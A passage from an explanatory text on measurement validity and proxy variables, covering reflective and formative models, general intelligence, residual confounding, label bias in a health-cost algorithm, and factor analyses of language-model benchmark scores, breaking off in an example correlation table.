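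Borsboom distinguishes validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether the test has it. This distinction is compatible with Kane's point, because a match with theory can be evidence that a test is valid without being what makes it valid. That seems right, and it means that the two sides will often need the same studies, though they disagree about which to do first. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study the processes by which an attribute affects the answers, instead of collecting its correlations with other attributes. For a reasoning test, this would mean finding out how people reach their answers.

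### A composite of its indicators

People may keep appointments because they are conscientious, or keeping appointments may be part of what makes them count as conscientious. Borsboom (2006) uses this example in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* to show that psychological theories often leave open which of these relations holds.

In a reflective model, the target causes the indicators. Each indicator has the same kind of equation as the thermometers earlier:

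xᵢ = wᵢτ + εᵢ

Here τ is the target, and wᵢ and εᵢ are the weight and error of indicator xᵢ. In a formative model, the indicators make up the target:

τ = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃

Each v is the weight of an indicator in the total. Some formative models add a term for influences that the indicators leave out. Socioeconomic status is the usual example, with income, education and neighbourhood as the indicators. A pay rise causes an increase in a person's status rather than resulting from one.

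A reflective model with positive weights predicts that the indicators will correlate, because they share a cause. The standard version also predicts that they won't correlate among people with the same value of τ. A formative model makes neither prediction. A status index, for example, can include income and education even if the two are unrelated.

The difference matters when someone drops an indicator. If you remove one of five thermometers from a room, you may get a less precise estimate, but you are still estimating the temperature of the room. In a formative model, removing an indicator changes the target. Suppose an index of status, with each part scored from 0 to 100, is

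0.5 × income + 0.3 × education + 0.2 × neighbourhood.

Ana has scores of 80, 40 and 50, so her status is 40 + 12 + 10 = 62. Ben has 50, 90 and 60, so his is 25 + 27 + 12 = 64. Without education, Ana has 50 points and Ben has 37. The order reverses because the shorter index measures a different quantity, not because it corrects an error in the first ranking.

A spelling test can look like a formative model but behave differently. If the target is the share of 5,000 listed words that a child can spell, a test might sample 50 of them. Dropping a few of the 50 at random makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the target, whereas dropping words from the list of 5,000 does.

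Composites are useful when a decision depends on several things at once and nobody thinks they share a single cause. Anyone who builds one has to state what it includes and how much each part counts. The main objection to composites is that they don't measure anything. Borsboom suggests calling the practice "indexing", since the choice of indicators is a matter of convention and usefulness. On this view, we can ask whether a survey question validly measures income, but not whether an index that includes income validly measures status.

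A defender who accepts the new name can still check the index for errors, such as wrong figures or the omission of something its own definition includes. Researchers can also test whether the index works as a single variable for a given purpose. For example, if education affects health much more than the index's weights imply, a single number for status will predict health worse than the separate parts would.

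Trouble starts when people treat a composite as a cause. Principal components analysis, a common method of summarising many variables, makes this easy to do. It looks for the weighted sum that varies most between people, with a limit on the size of the weights. For two variables that each have a variance of 1 and a positive correlation r, the first component is

(x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1 + r.

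If r is .5, the component accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units of variance, or 75%. This calculation uses only the correlation, so the answer is the same whether x₁ causes x₂, a third thing causes both, or each affects the other. We therefore can't tell from the component which is true.

Analyses of personality questionnaires often produce five components, known as the Big Five, which include extraversion and conscientiousness. According to Borsboom, some researchers described these components as biologically based tendencies that cause behaviour. When several of them tested a reflective model, in which five traits cause people's answers, it fitted poorly, and they blamed the testing method. Borsboom thinks the mistake was treating components as causes. However, the poor fit does not rule out five real traits, because the model may have failed for another reason, such as assuming that each question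 reflects only one trait.

A reflective model can fit well even when the items have no common cause. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions, and a standard model of ability fitted them perfectly. Five continuous traits can also produce the same averages, variances and correlations as six distinct types of people. Good fit is some evidence for a common cause, but it is weaker evidence if other explanations would fit equally well.

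### The measuring procedure or the criterion

In 1950 the psychologist Anne Anastasi called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. On this view, the target is the outcome that the test predicts. Operationalism, Bridgman's view of physical quantities, is stricter and identifies the target with the measuring procedure.

Both are attractive because they leave little room for hidden theory. According to Kane, operational definitions entered physics after Einstein's theory of relativity overturned common-sense assumptions about space and time. A definition that lists only what people did makes fewer assumptions that could later prove false. For instance, if the broadband company counts an enquiry as resolved whenever the customer makes no further contact within seven days, anyone with the records can check the figure. The only errors are departures from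 the procedure, such as a phone call that nobody logged.

Under strict operationalism, every test has its own target. Borsboom and colleagues consider a test with three questions, a, b and c. Questions a and b form one procedure, and b and c form another, so the two procedures must measure different things. It then makes no sense to ask whether all three questions measure the same ability. Adaptive tests, which choose harder or easier questions based on a person's earlier answers, would not compare people on the same target.

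Anastasi's version shares the weakness of criterion validity, that the criterion may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who treats counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and who checks this sign against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. There is no obvious reason to trust the blotter over the dots, so it would be more sensible to treat both as imperfect evidence of the same trait. Anastasi partly agrees, accepting elsewhere in the article that a test can be interpreted through its relations to many kinds of behaviour, none of which is the final criterion.

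Kane's answer to these objections is to keep operational definitions and limit what people conclude from them. Some psychologists defined intelligence as the score on a particular test but still treated the score as intelligence in the ordinary sense, which brought back all the assumptions the definition was supposed to keep out. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the hours since it last ate, as long as nobody forgets that an active animal may need food sooner than a resting one. This answer works for a fixed routine but is less useful for predicting how the animal will behave after a day of exercise.

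### An interpretation and its use

Messick and Kane evaluate the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions based on those conclusions. Kane asks testers to state and evaluate each inference and decision. The conclusion may be that an attribute causes the scores, that a theory explains them, or just that someone completed a set of tasks. In this approach, an error is a mistaken or unsupported step between the score and the decision.

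This approach suits the way institutions use tests. An employer may have excellent evidence that a test measures mathematical knowledge but no evidence that people who know more mathematics do the job better. Evidence that the test measures knowledge would then not be enough to support using it for hiring.

Borsboom objects that an interpretation can be valid even when the test is useless. His example is the "number test", whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the results as measuring no psychological attribute. Evidence supports this interpretation, so it is valid, but nobody would call the test itself valid.

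Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009), in *The end of construct validity*, add the case of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from things as they burned. If validity depends on the evidence at the time, a measure of phlogiston could have been valid until chemists refuted the theory. On the causal view, it was never valid, because phlogiston never existed.

A defender of Kane's approach can reply that "valid" here means "justified", and people can be justified in believing something false. Someone who has to act on a score today can use only today's evidence. The interpretation of the number test is valid because so little is claimed. These replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them concedes that a well-supported interpretation may still be wrong about what exists.

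The things a good test should do can also conflict. Borsboom imagines a medical school that selects students from two ethnic groups by IQ score. Suppose the test measures intelligence in the same way in both groups, but intelligence varies more in one group than in the other. Scores contain random error, so the best prediction for each student lies between their score and their group's average, at a point that depends on how much the group varies. The same score will therefore predict different performance in the two groups. To admit the students with the best prospects, the school might need a cut-off of 115 for one group and 120 for the other, which many people would consider unfair. A single cut-off avoids this but predicts performance less well.

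Borsboom concludes that no single "degree of validity" can combine accurate measurement, good prediction and fairness. Kane agrees that accurate measurement and equal prediction are different, but argues that guidance for testers has to cover both, because employers and universities face legal and ethical problems when predictions differ between groups. Evaluating each claim separately, as Kane recommends, makes the conflict visible. The school still has to decide which aim matters more, because further evidence about the test can't determine that.

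### General intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a single general factor, now called g. Whether g causes these correlations or only summarizes them depends on how they arose.

Cronbach and Meehl give an imaginary history of such a factor. A tester tries seven tasks and finds that four of them correlate: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities. Reaction time and two tests of perception do not. The tester decides that intelligence is skill with words, and later evidence seems to support this, since low scorers misread complicated instructions and struggle to express their ideas. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the tester explains entirely in mime, correlates strongly with the same factor, so intelligence can no longer be just skill with words. The correlations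 have helped the tester describe the factor better, but they have not shown that one thing causes the scores.

The common-cause explanation uses the reflective model, with g as τ. Suppose each test score has a variance of 1 and a weight of about .71. Any two tests then correlate at .71 × .71, or about .5.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and co-authors proposed mutualism, an explanation without a general factor. Each child has several separate abilities, each of which grows towards its own limit. The limits are unrelated, so a child with a high limit for memory is no more likely than others to have a high limit for vocabulary. But the abilities help one another grow. A better memory makes it easier to learn words, for instance, and a larger vocabulary may make some things easier to remember.

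A simplified version with three abilities shows how this produces correlations. Once growth has settled, the level of the first ability is

x₁ = K₁ + m(x₂ + x₃),

and the other two have matching equations. K₁ is the level that the first ability would reach without help, and m is how much each ability helps each of the others. If m is 0.2, solving the three equations gives

x₁ = (10K₁ + 2.5K₂ + 2.5K₃)/9.

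Each ability now depends on all three of the original limits. If the limits are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the first two abilities is

(10 × 2.5 + 2.5 × 10 + 2.5 × 2.5)/(10² + 2.5² + 2.5²) = 56.25/112.5 = .5.

The other pairs have the same correlation. If tests measured these abilities perfectly, the test scores' correlations would match those from the common-cause model, and a model with one general factor would fit them exactly. Testing more people would make the estimate of .5 more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

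Experiments could give better evidence, because training has different effects in the two models. In the model where abilities help each other, if training raises K₁ by 9 points, the first ability eventually rises by 10 and each of the others by 2.5. In the common-cause model, training that improves only one ability leaves the others unchanged, while a rise in g improves them all. A real experiment would be harder to interpret, since memory training might also raise g a little. Researchers could also follow children over time to see whether early gains in one ability come before gains in another. Both explanations may be partly true.

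Which explanation is right may not matter for predicting school results, but it matters a great deal to someone searching for the biological basis of g, which may not exist. If mutualism is the whole explanation, an IQ test is not a valid measure of g under the causal definition. Its overall score would be a composite, although its parts may be valid measures of separate abilities.

Psychologists have applied similar ideas to attributes other than intelligence. In *Deconstructing the construct*, Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues propose treating some attributes as systems of variables that affect one another. In depression, for example, poor sleep may cause tiredness, which may make it harder to concentrate. In *Measurement targets for network constructs in psychopathology*, van Bork, Lunansky and Borsboom (2024) consider what the target of measurement should then be. A clinician might want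 to know how severe the symptoms are now, or how strongly they keep one another going, and two patients with equally severe symptoms could differ greatly in the second respect.

### Matching the target to the use

The intended use usually narrows the choice. A useful question is whether two measures that disagree can both be right. If one must be wrong, the target exists apart from both, but if both can be right, they may be different procedures or composites with different parts. Another useful question is whether a change in one indicator would change the target itself or only the evidence about it.

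| What you want to do | Treat the target as | "Valid" means | An error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain scores, or predict the effect of changing the attribute | An attribute that causes the scores | The attribute exists, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Anything else that affects a score |
| Investigate something that you only partly understand | A construct in a network of laws | Results fit the network's predictions | A mismatch, which may come from the test, theory or experiment |
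| Summarise several things that matter to a decision | A composite of its indicators | The parts are accurate and match the stated definition | A wrong figure, or a missing part |
| Repeat a fixed routine | The procedure itself | The tester followed the procedure | A departure from the procedure |
| Forecast one known outcome | The criterion | Scores predict the outcome | A wrong forecast |
| Justify a decision about people or systems | An interpretation for that use | Evidence supports each step from score to decision | A mistaken or unsupported step |

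A target can move from one row to another as knowledge improves. Kane points out that a causal account of how an attribute produces scores normally comes late in a research programme because it requires a theory. Until then, a tester can define a scale by its tasks and say so. Some researchers start with an established test and build causal models of how people solve its questions. These models may eventually justify treating the score as a measure of an underlying ability.

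The uses also call for different questions. To measure one attribute, a tester wants questions that correlate, because they should all reflect it. Borsboom notes that the best questions for forecasting an outcome each add new information, so a good forecasting test often contains questions that correlate only weakly with one another. A tester who selects questions only for how well they forecast should not expect the total score to measure a single attribute.

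The same choice arises with AI benchmarks. Suppose a law firm averages a language model's scores on tests of legal knowledge, writing and arithmetic because its staff need all three. The average is a composite, and if the firm replaces arithmetic with translation, it can't compare the new averages with the old ones. If the firm instead says that the average reflects general reasoning ability, and expects a high-scoring model to do well at tax planning, it is claiming that this ability causes the scores. Even if models that score high on one test tend to score high on the others, that would not establish the claim, for the same reason that correlations among mental tests do not establish g, so the firm would do better to test the model on tax planning directly.

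## Modelling how the proxy depends on the target

We can write a claim like the law firm's, that general reasoning ability causes benchmark scores, as an equation. A simple measurement model is

score = loading × target + nuisance + error.

The loading is how many points the score rises when the target rises by one unit, like the weight w in the thermometer equations. The nuisance is anything else that affects the score consistently, and it produces what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. The error is the remainder, such as lucky guesses and careless slips. Unlike the nuisance, it tends to average out over many scores.

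Researchers can observe only the left-hand side of the equation. They therefore collect several scores for each person and use factor analysis, which looks for a few latent variables, called factors, that would produce the correlations between the scores. However large the sample, the correlations leave four things open:

- The scale of a factor is arbitrary. If we double everyone's value and halve the loadings, the predicted scores stay the same. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, describe two common conventions, which are to give the factor a variance of 1 or to borrow the units of one indicator.
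- The sign is arbitrary too. A factor for anxiety fits exactly as well as a factor for calmness with all the loadings reversed.
- Two or more factors can be rotated, which means replaced by mixtures of themselves. Suppose a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on verbal ability and 0 on mathematical ability. We could instead describe people by their overall ability and by how far they lean towards words over numbers. The test then loads about 0.57 on each, and the predicted correlations do not change.
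- The name comes from the researcher. Factor analysis produces a column of loadings, and someone has to look at the tests and decide to call the factor "ability".

A wrong scale or sign is easy to put right once somebody notices it. A wrong name can survive a great deal of data.

### Three tests with the same flaw

Suppose a language model marks three written tests of reasoning and gives extra credit for long answers. The scores on each test have a variance of 1. Each test loads 0.7 on ability, A, and 0.6 on verbosity, V, the tendency to write at length:

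x = 0.7A + 0.6V + e

Ability and verbosity also have variances of 1 and are uncorrelated, and the errors on the three tests are unrelated. Ability then contributes 0.7² = .49 to the variance of each test, verbosity contributes 0.6² = .36, and the other .15 is error. Any two tests share both ability and verbosity, so they correlate at

.49 + .36 = .85.

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know that verbosity affects the scores fits a model with one factor. The model fits perfectly with a loading of about .92 on every test, because .92 × .92 gives the correlation of about .85 between each pair of tests. With only three tests, this is weak evidence, since the model has three loadings to match three correlations. But the model would also fit perfectly with twenty tests that had the same flaw.

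The factor is a mixture of ability and verbosity:

F = (0.7A + 0.6V)/.92 = .76A + .65V

It therefore correlates only about .76 with ability, which accounts for 58% of its variance. The researcher could not detect this from the usual statistics. The average of the three tests has a reliability of .94, but it correlates only .74 with ability. If the researcher adds hundreds more tests of the same kind, the reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with ability never rises above .76.

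The correlations also can't show how much of the factor is ability. If the tests loaded 0.9 on ability and 0.2 on verbosity, they would again correlate at .81 + .04 = .85, and the factor would correlate .98 with ability. With the loadings swapped, the tests would still correlate at .85, but the factor would correlate only .22 with ability. A strong factor shows that the tests have a lot in common, but any of these three explanations could account for that.

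To separate ability from verbosity, the researcher needs measures that depend on them differently. A multiple-choice test might load 0.7 on ability and not at all on verbosity, so it would correlate .49 with each written test. The number of words a person writes might load 0.8 on verbosity alone, so it would correlate .48 with each written test and zero with the multiple-choice test. A single factor cannot produce this pattern, because the multiple-choice test and the word count would then correlate at about .28. The researcher still has to assume, from knowing how the multiple-choice test is marked, that verbosity does not affect its scores.

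### Effects, causes and common causes

The equation above suits a proxy that is an effect of its target. Millimet and Paloyo note that an observed variable can also cause the latent one, or correlate with it when neither causes the other. In the last case, the two often share a cause.

If the target is lung damage, breathlessness after climbing the stairs is an effect of it, and years of smoking are a cause. Yellow stains on the fingers share a cause with lung damage, because smoking produces both, but the stains don't affect the lungs. In a survey of the general population, all three proxies might correlate with lung damage about equally well.

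Breathlessness, smoking history and stained fingers can all indicate lung damage, but they would respond differently to changes. A treatment that repaired patients' lungs would reduce their breathlessness but not change their smoking history, so a researcher who relied on that history would wrongly conclude that the treatment had failed. Persuading people not to start smoking would prevent lung damage, but scrubbing the stains off smokers' fingers would not. If smokers switched to cigarettes that left no stains, stains would stop indicating lung damage even though smoking was as harmful as before.

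A proxy may both depend on its target and affect it. Illness raises spending on health care, but the care this spending pays for may also make people healthier. Someone who uses spending as a proxy for illness should therefore model both effects before interpreting a high figure.

### A poor proxy as a control variable

Researchers often use a proxy to hold something constant while they study something else. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients with weak immune systems, who are also more likely to become seriously ill. Simply comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't would make it look harmful. Researchers therefore control for immune status by comparing patients whose immune status is the same.

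Researchers can control for a confounder only as well as they can measure it. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of HIV treatment. Researchers commonly control for a patient's CD4 count, the number of certain immune cells in the blood, because doctors use it to decide when to begin treatment. But the counts are known to be prone to error, and even an accurate count describes a changing immune system at only one moment.

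For example, suppose severity and the dose of the drug each have a variance of 1 and correlate at .5. Each extra unit of severity adds one unit of later illness, and the drug has no effect. A regression of later illness on dose alone estimates a harmful effect of 0.5 per unit of dose. Adding true severity to the regression gives the correct estimate, 0. If the researchers have only a proxy equal to severity plus random error with a variance of 1, adding that proxy instead gives an estimated harmful effect of 0.29 per unit of dose.

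*The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) breaks the remaining bias into three parts, which we can multiply together. They are the effect of severity on the outcome, the variance of the proxy's error, and a term for how closely the dose follows the proxy. Here they give

1 × 1 × 0.25/(1 − 0.125) = 0.29.

The 0.25 is the slope when we predict the dose from the proxy, and the 0.125 is the share of the variation in dose that the proxy explains. A better proxy helps only partly. If its error variance were only 0.25, giving a reliability of .8, the drug would still appear to do 0.125 units of harm.

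Economists call this residual confounding. *The Perilous Use of Proxy Variables* (2020) demonstrated it with data from a European survey of health, ageing and retirement. Estimates changed substantially depending on how well the proxies represented the constructs. Poor proxies removed too little of the spurious relationship.

Millimet and Paloyo prove that no index formed as a weighted sum of proxies can guarantee correct estimates for both the latent variable and the other variables in a regression, except in special cases. One such case is when the other variables add no information about the latent one beyond what the proxies give. The choice of weights also matters. In their example, two proxies for the same thing have error variances of 0.5 and 4. Principal components analysis of the raw scores gives weights of 0.26 to the accurate proxy and 0.97 to the noisy one, because it gives the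 most weight to whatever varies most. The best weights for estimating the latent variable would be 0.62 and 0.08. Rescaling both proxies to the same variance first reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Adding more proxies to the regression has limits too. *Causal Inference in Possibly Nonlinear Factor Models* (2020) shows that controlling for a moderate number of noisy proxies does not fully adjust for the latent variable. Using past values of the outcome as proxies adds another problem, because whatever disturbed the most recent value may also disturb the outcome.

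A noisy control is often better than none, as in the example, but not always. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, studied a yes-or-no confounder with a proxy whose errors do not depend on the treatment or the outcome. Under a condition that researchers can check in their data, adjusting for the proxy gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the truth. Peña (2021), in *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, points out that the adjusted estimate does not always lie between the two, and finds other conditions under which adjusting still brings it closer to the truth, even if the confounder raises the outcome in treated people and lowers it in untreated people.

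A negative control, such as an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, can reveal leftover confounding. If patients who took the drug already had more infections in the month before their first dose, the drug did not cause them, and the two groups must differ in some way that the researchers have missed. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* pairs such an outcome with a second proxy on the treatment side to correct the estimate. Researchers with two ordinary proxies can also use one to correct for the error in the other, but Millimet and Paloyo warn that this works only if the errors are unrelated, which they think is rare. The three reasoning tests would not meet this condition, because verbosity affects them all.

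### When the link differs between groups

In the simple equation, the loading is the same for everyone and no group scores higher for reasons unrelated to the target. Jacobs and Wallach give an example where this is wrong. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Someone who compared the average reported heights of men and women on such a site would therefore overestimate the difference, however many profiles they collected.

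A measure has measurement invariance if people with the same value of the target have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The medical school example earlier assumed this when it supposed that the test measured intelligence in the same way in both groups. To allow for a failure of invariance, we can give each group its own starting point, c:

score = c + loading × target + error

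If two groups have different values of c, equal scores no longer mean equal targets. The loading can also differ, in which case the gap between the groups' expected scores at the same target value grows or shrinks as the target rises. When a single test question or indicator differs between groups in this way, psychometricians call it differential item functioning.

Using a proxy that lacks invariance as a model's training label causes label bias, as happened with a widely used algorithm in American health care.

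### The health-cost algorithm

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to choose who should get them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people a year at the time. The one they studied predicted the cost of each patient's care, and its users took the prediction as a measure of need.

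Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and had access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, which outside researchers rarely have. Their main sample was 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending. It did not use race. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

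At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal risk scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

Checking the algorithm against its own label, cost, would have shown little wrong. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the link between cost and health differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. They had lower spending on inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. In the equation, c was lower for Black patients, so an accurate prediction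 of cost understated their needs.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, such as difficulty travelling to appointments or getting time off work, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

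In one estimate of how much the label mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used information about patients' actual health that a hospital would not have when making a prediction.

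They also trained three new models that differed only in their labels: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Among patients held back from training, the 3% with the highest scores were 14.1% Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. That difference matters little to a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients, but one that mainly wants to cut spending might still prefer to predict total cost, or perhaps avoidable cost.

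Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar risk scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### What several proxies can and cannot correct

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions replaces one proxy with another, which may have its own flaws. For example, some conditions go undiagnosed, and this may be more common in a group with less access to care. *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) instead modelled health as a latent variable with eight indicators: the number of chronic conditions, total costs, avoidable costs, blood pressure, cholesterol, and the severity of diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. The model predicted latent health from the previous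 year's records, and the indicators from latent health.

They fitted the model to half of the data that Obermeyer's group released, and made predictions for the other half with race set to the same value for everyone. They compared Black and White patients with equal risk scores. Under a copy of the cost-based score, White patients had 0.963 fewer chronic conditions than Black patients. When they applied a standard fairness correction to predicted cost, the gap was still 0.577. With latent health as the label, the gap fell to 0.051, and the 95% confidence interval included zero.

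This is encouraging, but the check is not fully independent, because the number of chronic conditions was both an indicator in the model and the measure used to judge it. A check against an indicator the model had not used would have been stronger.

Boeschoten and colleagues also let the link between health and cost differ by race. At equal latent health, log costs were 0.198 higher for White patients, so the health system spent about 21.9% more on them (e^0.198 ≈ 1.219). The number of chronic conditions also differed strongly between the groups at equal latent health, while avoidable cost and kidney failure differed little.

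"Equal health" here means equal values of a factor that the model estimates from the same eight indicators. The model can reveal that one indicator is out of line with the others, but not a flaw they all share. If every indicator has a loading of 1 and understates illness in one group by 0.2 units, the data will look exactly as they would if that group were 0.2 units healthier. To rule this out, a researcher needs some reason from outside the model to trust at least one indicator.

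Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give conditions for trusting a proxy that depend on whether it is an effect or a cause of the target. If the proxy is an effect, people with the same target value should have the same distribution of proxy values in every group, a condition called measurement invariance. If the proxy is a cause, people with the same proxy value should have the same distribution of target values in every group. For example, years of smoking would be a biased proxy for lung damage if one group also breathed dirtier air, because its members would have more damage after the same number of years.

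They also tested a plausible fix for the health-cost algorithm. They first trained a model to predict spending without using race. At equal scores, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. When they added race as an input, spending at equal scores became about the same for both groups, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. A developer who checked only spending might have thought the problem was solved. A model given patients' race can learn that the health system spends less on Black patients and rank them lower. If the label were fair, the same information could have made the predictions fairer.

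The experiment used synthetic records with the same size and structure as the originals, so it is good evidence of how the mechanism works but adds no new evidence about real patients. It also treated chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health, which is hard to reconcile with the difference Boeschoten and colleagues found. Mhasawade and colleagues accept that their method needs at least one unbiased proxy and that nobody yet knows how to identify a biased proxy without one. In their simulations, where they knew the truth, a noisy but unbiased proxy showed a smaller gap than a more accurate one, so a small gap on a noisy proxy is not very reassuring.

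### Three ways to read one AI leaderboard

Researchers face the same modelling choices with AI benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) compared three statistical models of the same results from a public leaderboard for openly available language models. The results covered 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm, counting objects and following logical arguments. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so the results exclude more recent language models.

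Language models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of .64. Earlier researchers had found similar patterns, and two of them, Ilić and Gignac, named the main factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that this factor was largely a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of adjustable values, or parameters.

The first approach was an ordinary factor model, in which each score is a mixture of common factors plus a task-specific error. The second came from research on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a language model's size or training and its performance. It summarises the scores with principal components, which don't model task-specific errors separately, and uses the components to predict performance elsewhere. The third was Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model, which keeps the task-specific errors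 and also includes an effect of size on the factors and an S-shaped relationship between capability and score.

| Approach | Largest factors or components | Share of their variation that size explains |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model | One with 72% of the variance that the tasks share, then one with 16% | 47% and 42% |
| Principal components | One with at least 73% of all the variance | 53% for the first, in a typical run |
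| Structured capabilities | Three with 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance that the tasks share | 38%, 55% and 42% |

Someone using either of the first two approaches would probably conclude that language models differ mainly in one general ability, while the third approach suggests several. Kearns describes the first of its factors as strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks that need a feel for meaning, such as sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps. These descriptions are based on the tasks with high loadings, so they are as open to dispute as the label "ability" was in the verbosity example.

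Kearns's results give only limited support for the conclusion that including size reveals the single general factor to be an illusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost the same as before. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and size seems to have contributed little.

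The curve matters because it changes how much a given difference in scores counts. Kearns converted each score B, on a task where random guessing would get a share g right, with the formula

log[(B − g)/(1 − B)],

followed by a rescaling. On a task with two options, g is .5. A rise from 70% to 75% then adds about 0.41, and a rise from 90% to 95% adds about 0.81, twice as much. Since this choice can turn one large factor into two, the number of factors is partly a result of how the researcher relates scores to capabilities. An S-shaped curve is a reasonable choice for scores that cannot go above 100%, but a different curve might give a different number.

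Statistical fit did not clearly favour including size either. Including it made the usual measures of fit slightly worse but improved two indices that balance fit against model complexity.

Kearns also tested how well each approach could predict a task it had not used. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relationship to the omitted task using the lowest-scoring 80% of language models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Structured capabilities beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their average errors could easily be due to chance (p = .64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. Both did much better than size alone on average, so their scores contain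 useful information that size does not.

A general factor could correlate very strongly with size and still measure ability, because size may be one of ability's causes. Among schoolchildren, for example, a general factor in test scores would correlate strongly with age because older children know more. A more useful test is whether task scores still correlate among language models of similar size. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains and could reflect a general ability, similar training data, or skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

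## Testing whether the proxy tracks its target

To find out why language models' benchmark scores correlate, researchers need tests for which the possible explanations predict different results. If the cause is skill at multiple-choice questions, for example, the correlations should shrink when the same models have to write out their answers.

Tests of a proxy range from reading its questions to changing the target and checking whether the score changes too. The more demanding tests usually rule out more rival explanations, although a careful comparison of two measures can be more informative than a poorly run experiment. All of these tests require a named target, because without one there is no way to tell which results would count against the proxy.

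### Coverage of the definition

The easiest test checks content validity by comparing the proxy's questions with the written definition of the target. It counts against the proxy if the questions miss part of the definition or cover something outside it. The result depends on the target, since a page of sums may cover primary-school arithmetic well but mathematics as a whole badly.

Good coverage is weak evidence because it concerns the questions and not how people answer them. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of how well people interpret data. Scores did reflect reasoning, but they also depended strongly on a tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true", regardless of topic. A tester who only compared the topics with the definition would have missed this. Watching people work can reveal similar faults, such as a mathematics problem that pupils fail because they misread it.

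### Agreement and disagreement with other measures

A stronger test is to compare the proxy with other measures. The proxy should agree with other measures of the same target (convergent evidence) and correlate less with measures of different targets (discriminant evidence). Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new measure needs both.

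They also explained why the measures should use different methods. Two similar questionnaires may agree because people answer both in the same style, so their agreement shows little more than reliability. Agreement between a questionnaire and observed behaviour is better evidence, because the two share fewer sources of error.

A low correlation with another measure of the same target counts against the proxy, and so does a high correlation with a measure of something else. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, but .29 to .48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. The results did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

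Without a target, we can't tell which correlations should be high. Suppose a reasoning test correlates .7 with a reading test. That is encouraging if the target is general academic skill, but worrying if the target is reasoning as distinct from reading.

### A small multitrait-multimethod matrix

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. Suppose the broadband company wants to know how correct and how polite its assistant's replies are. Customers rate both qualities after each conversation, and a language model rates both from the transcript. The made-up correlations are:

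| | Correct (customer) | Polite (customer) | Correct (model) | Polite (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
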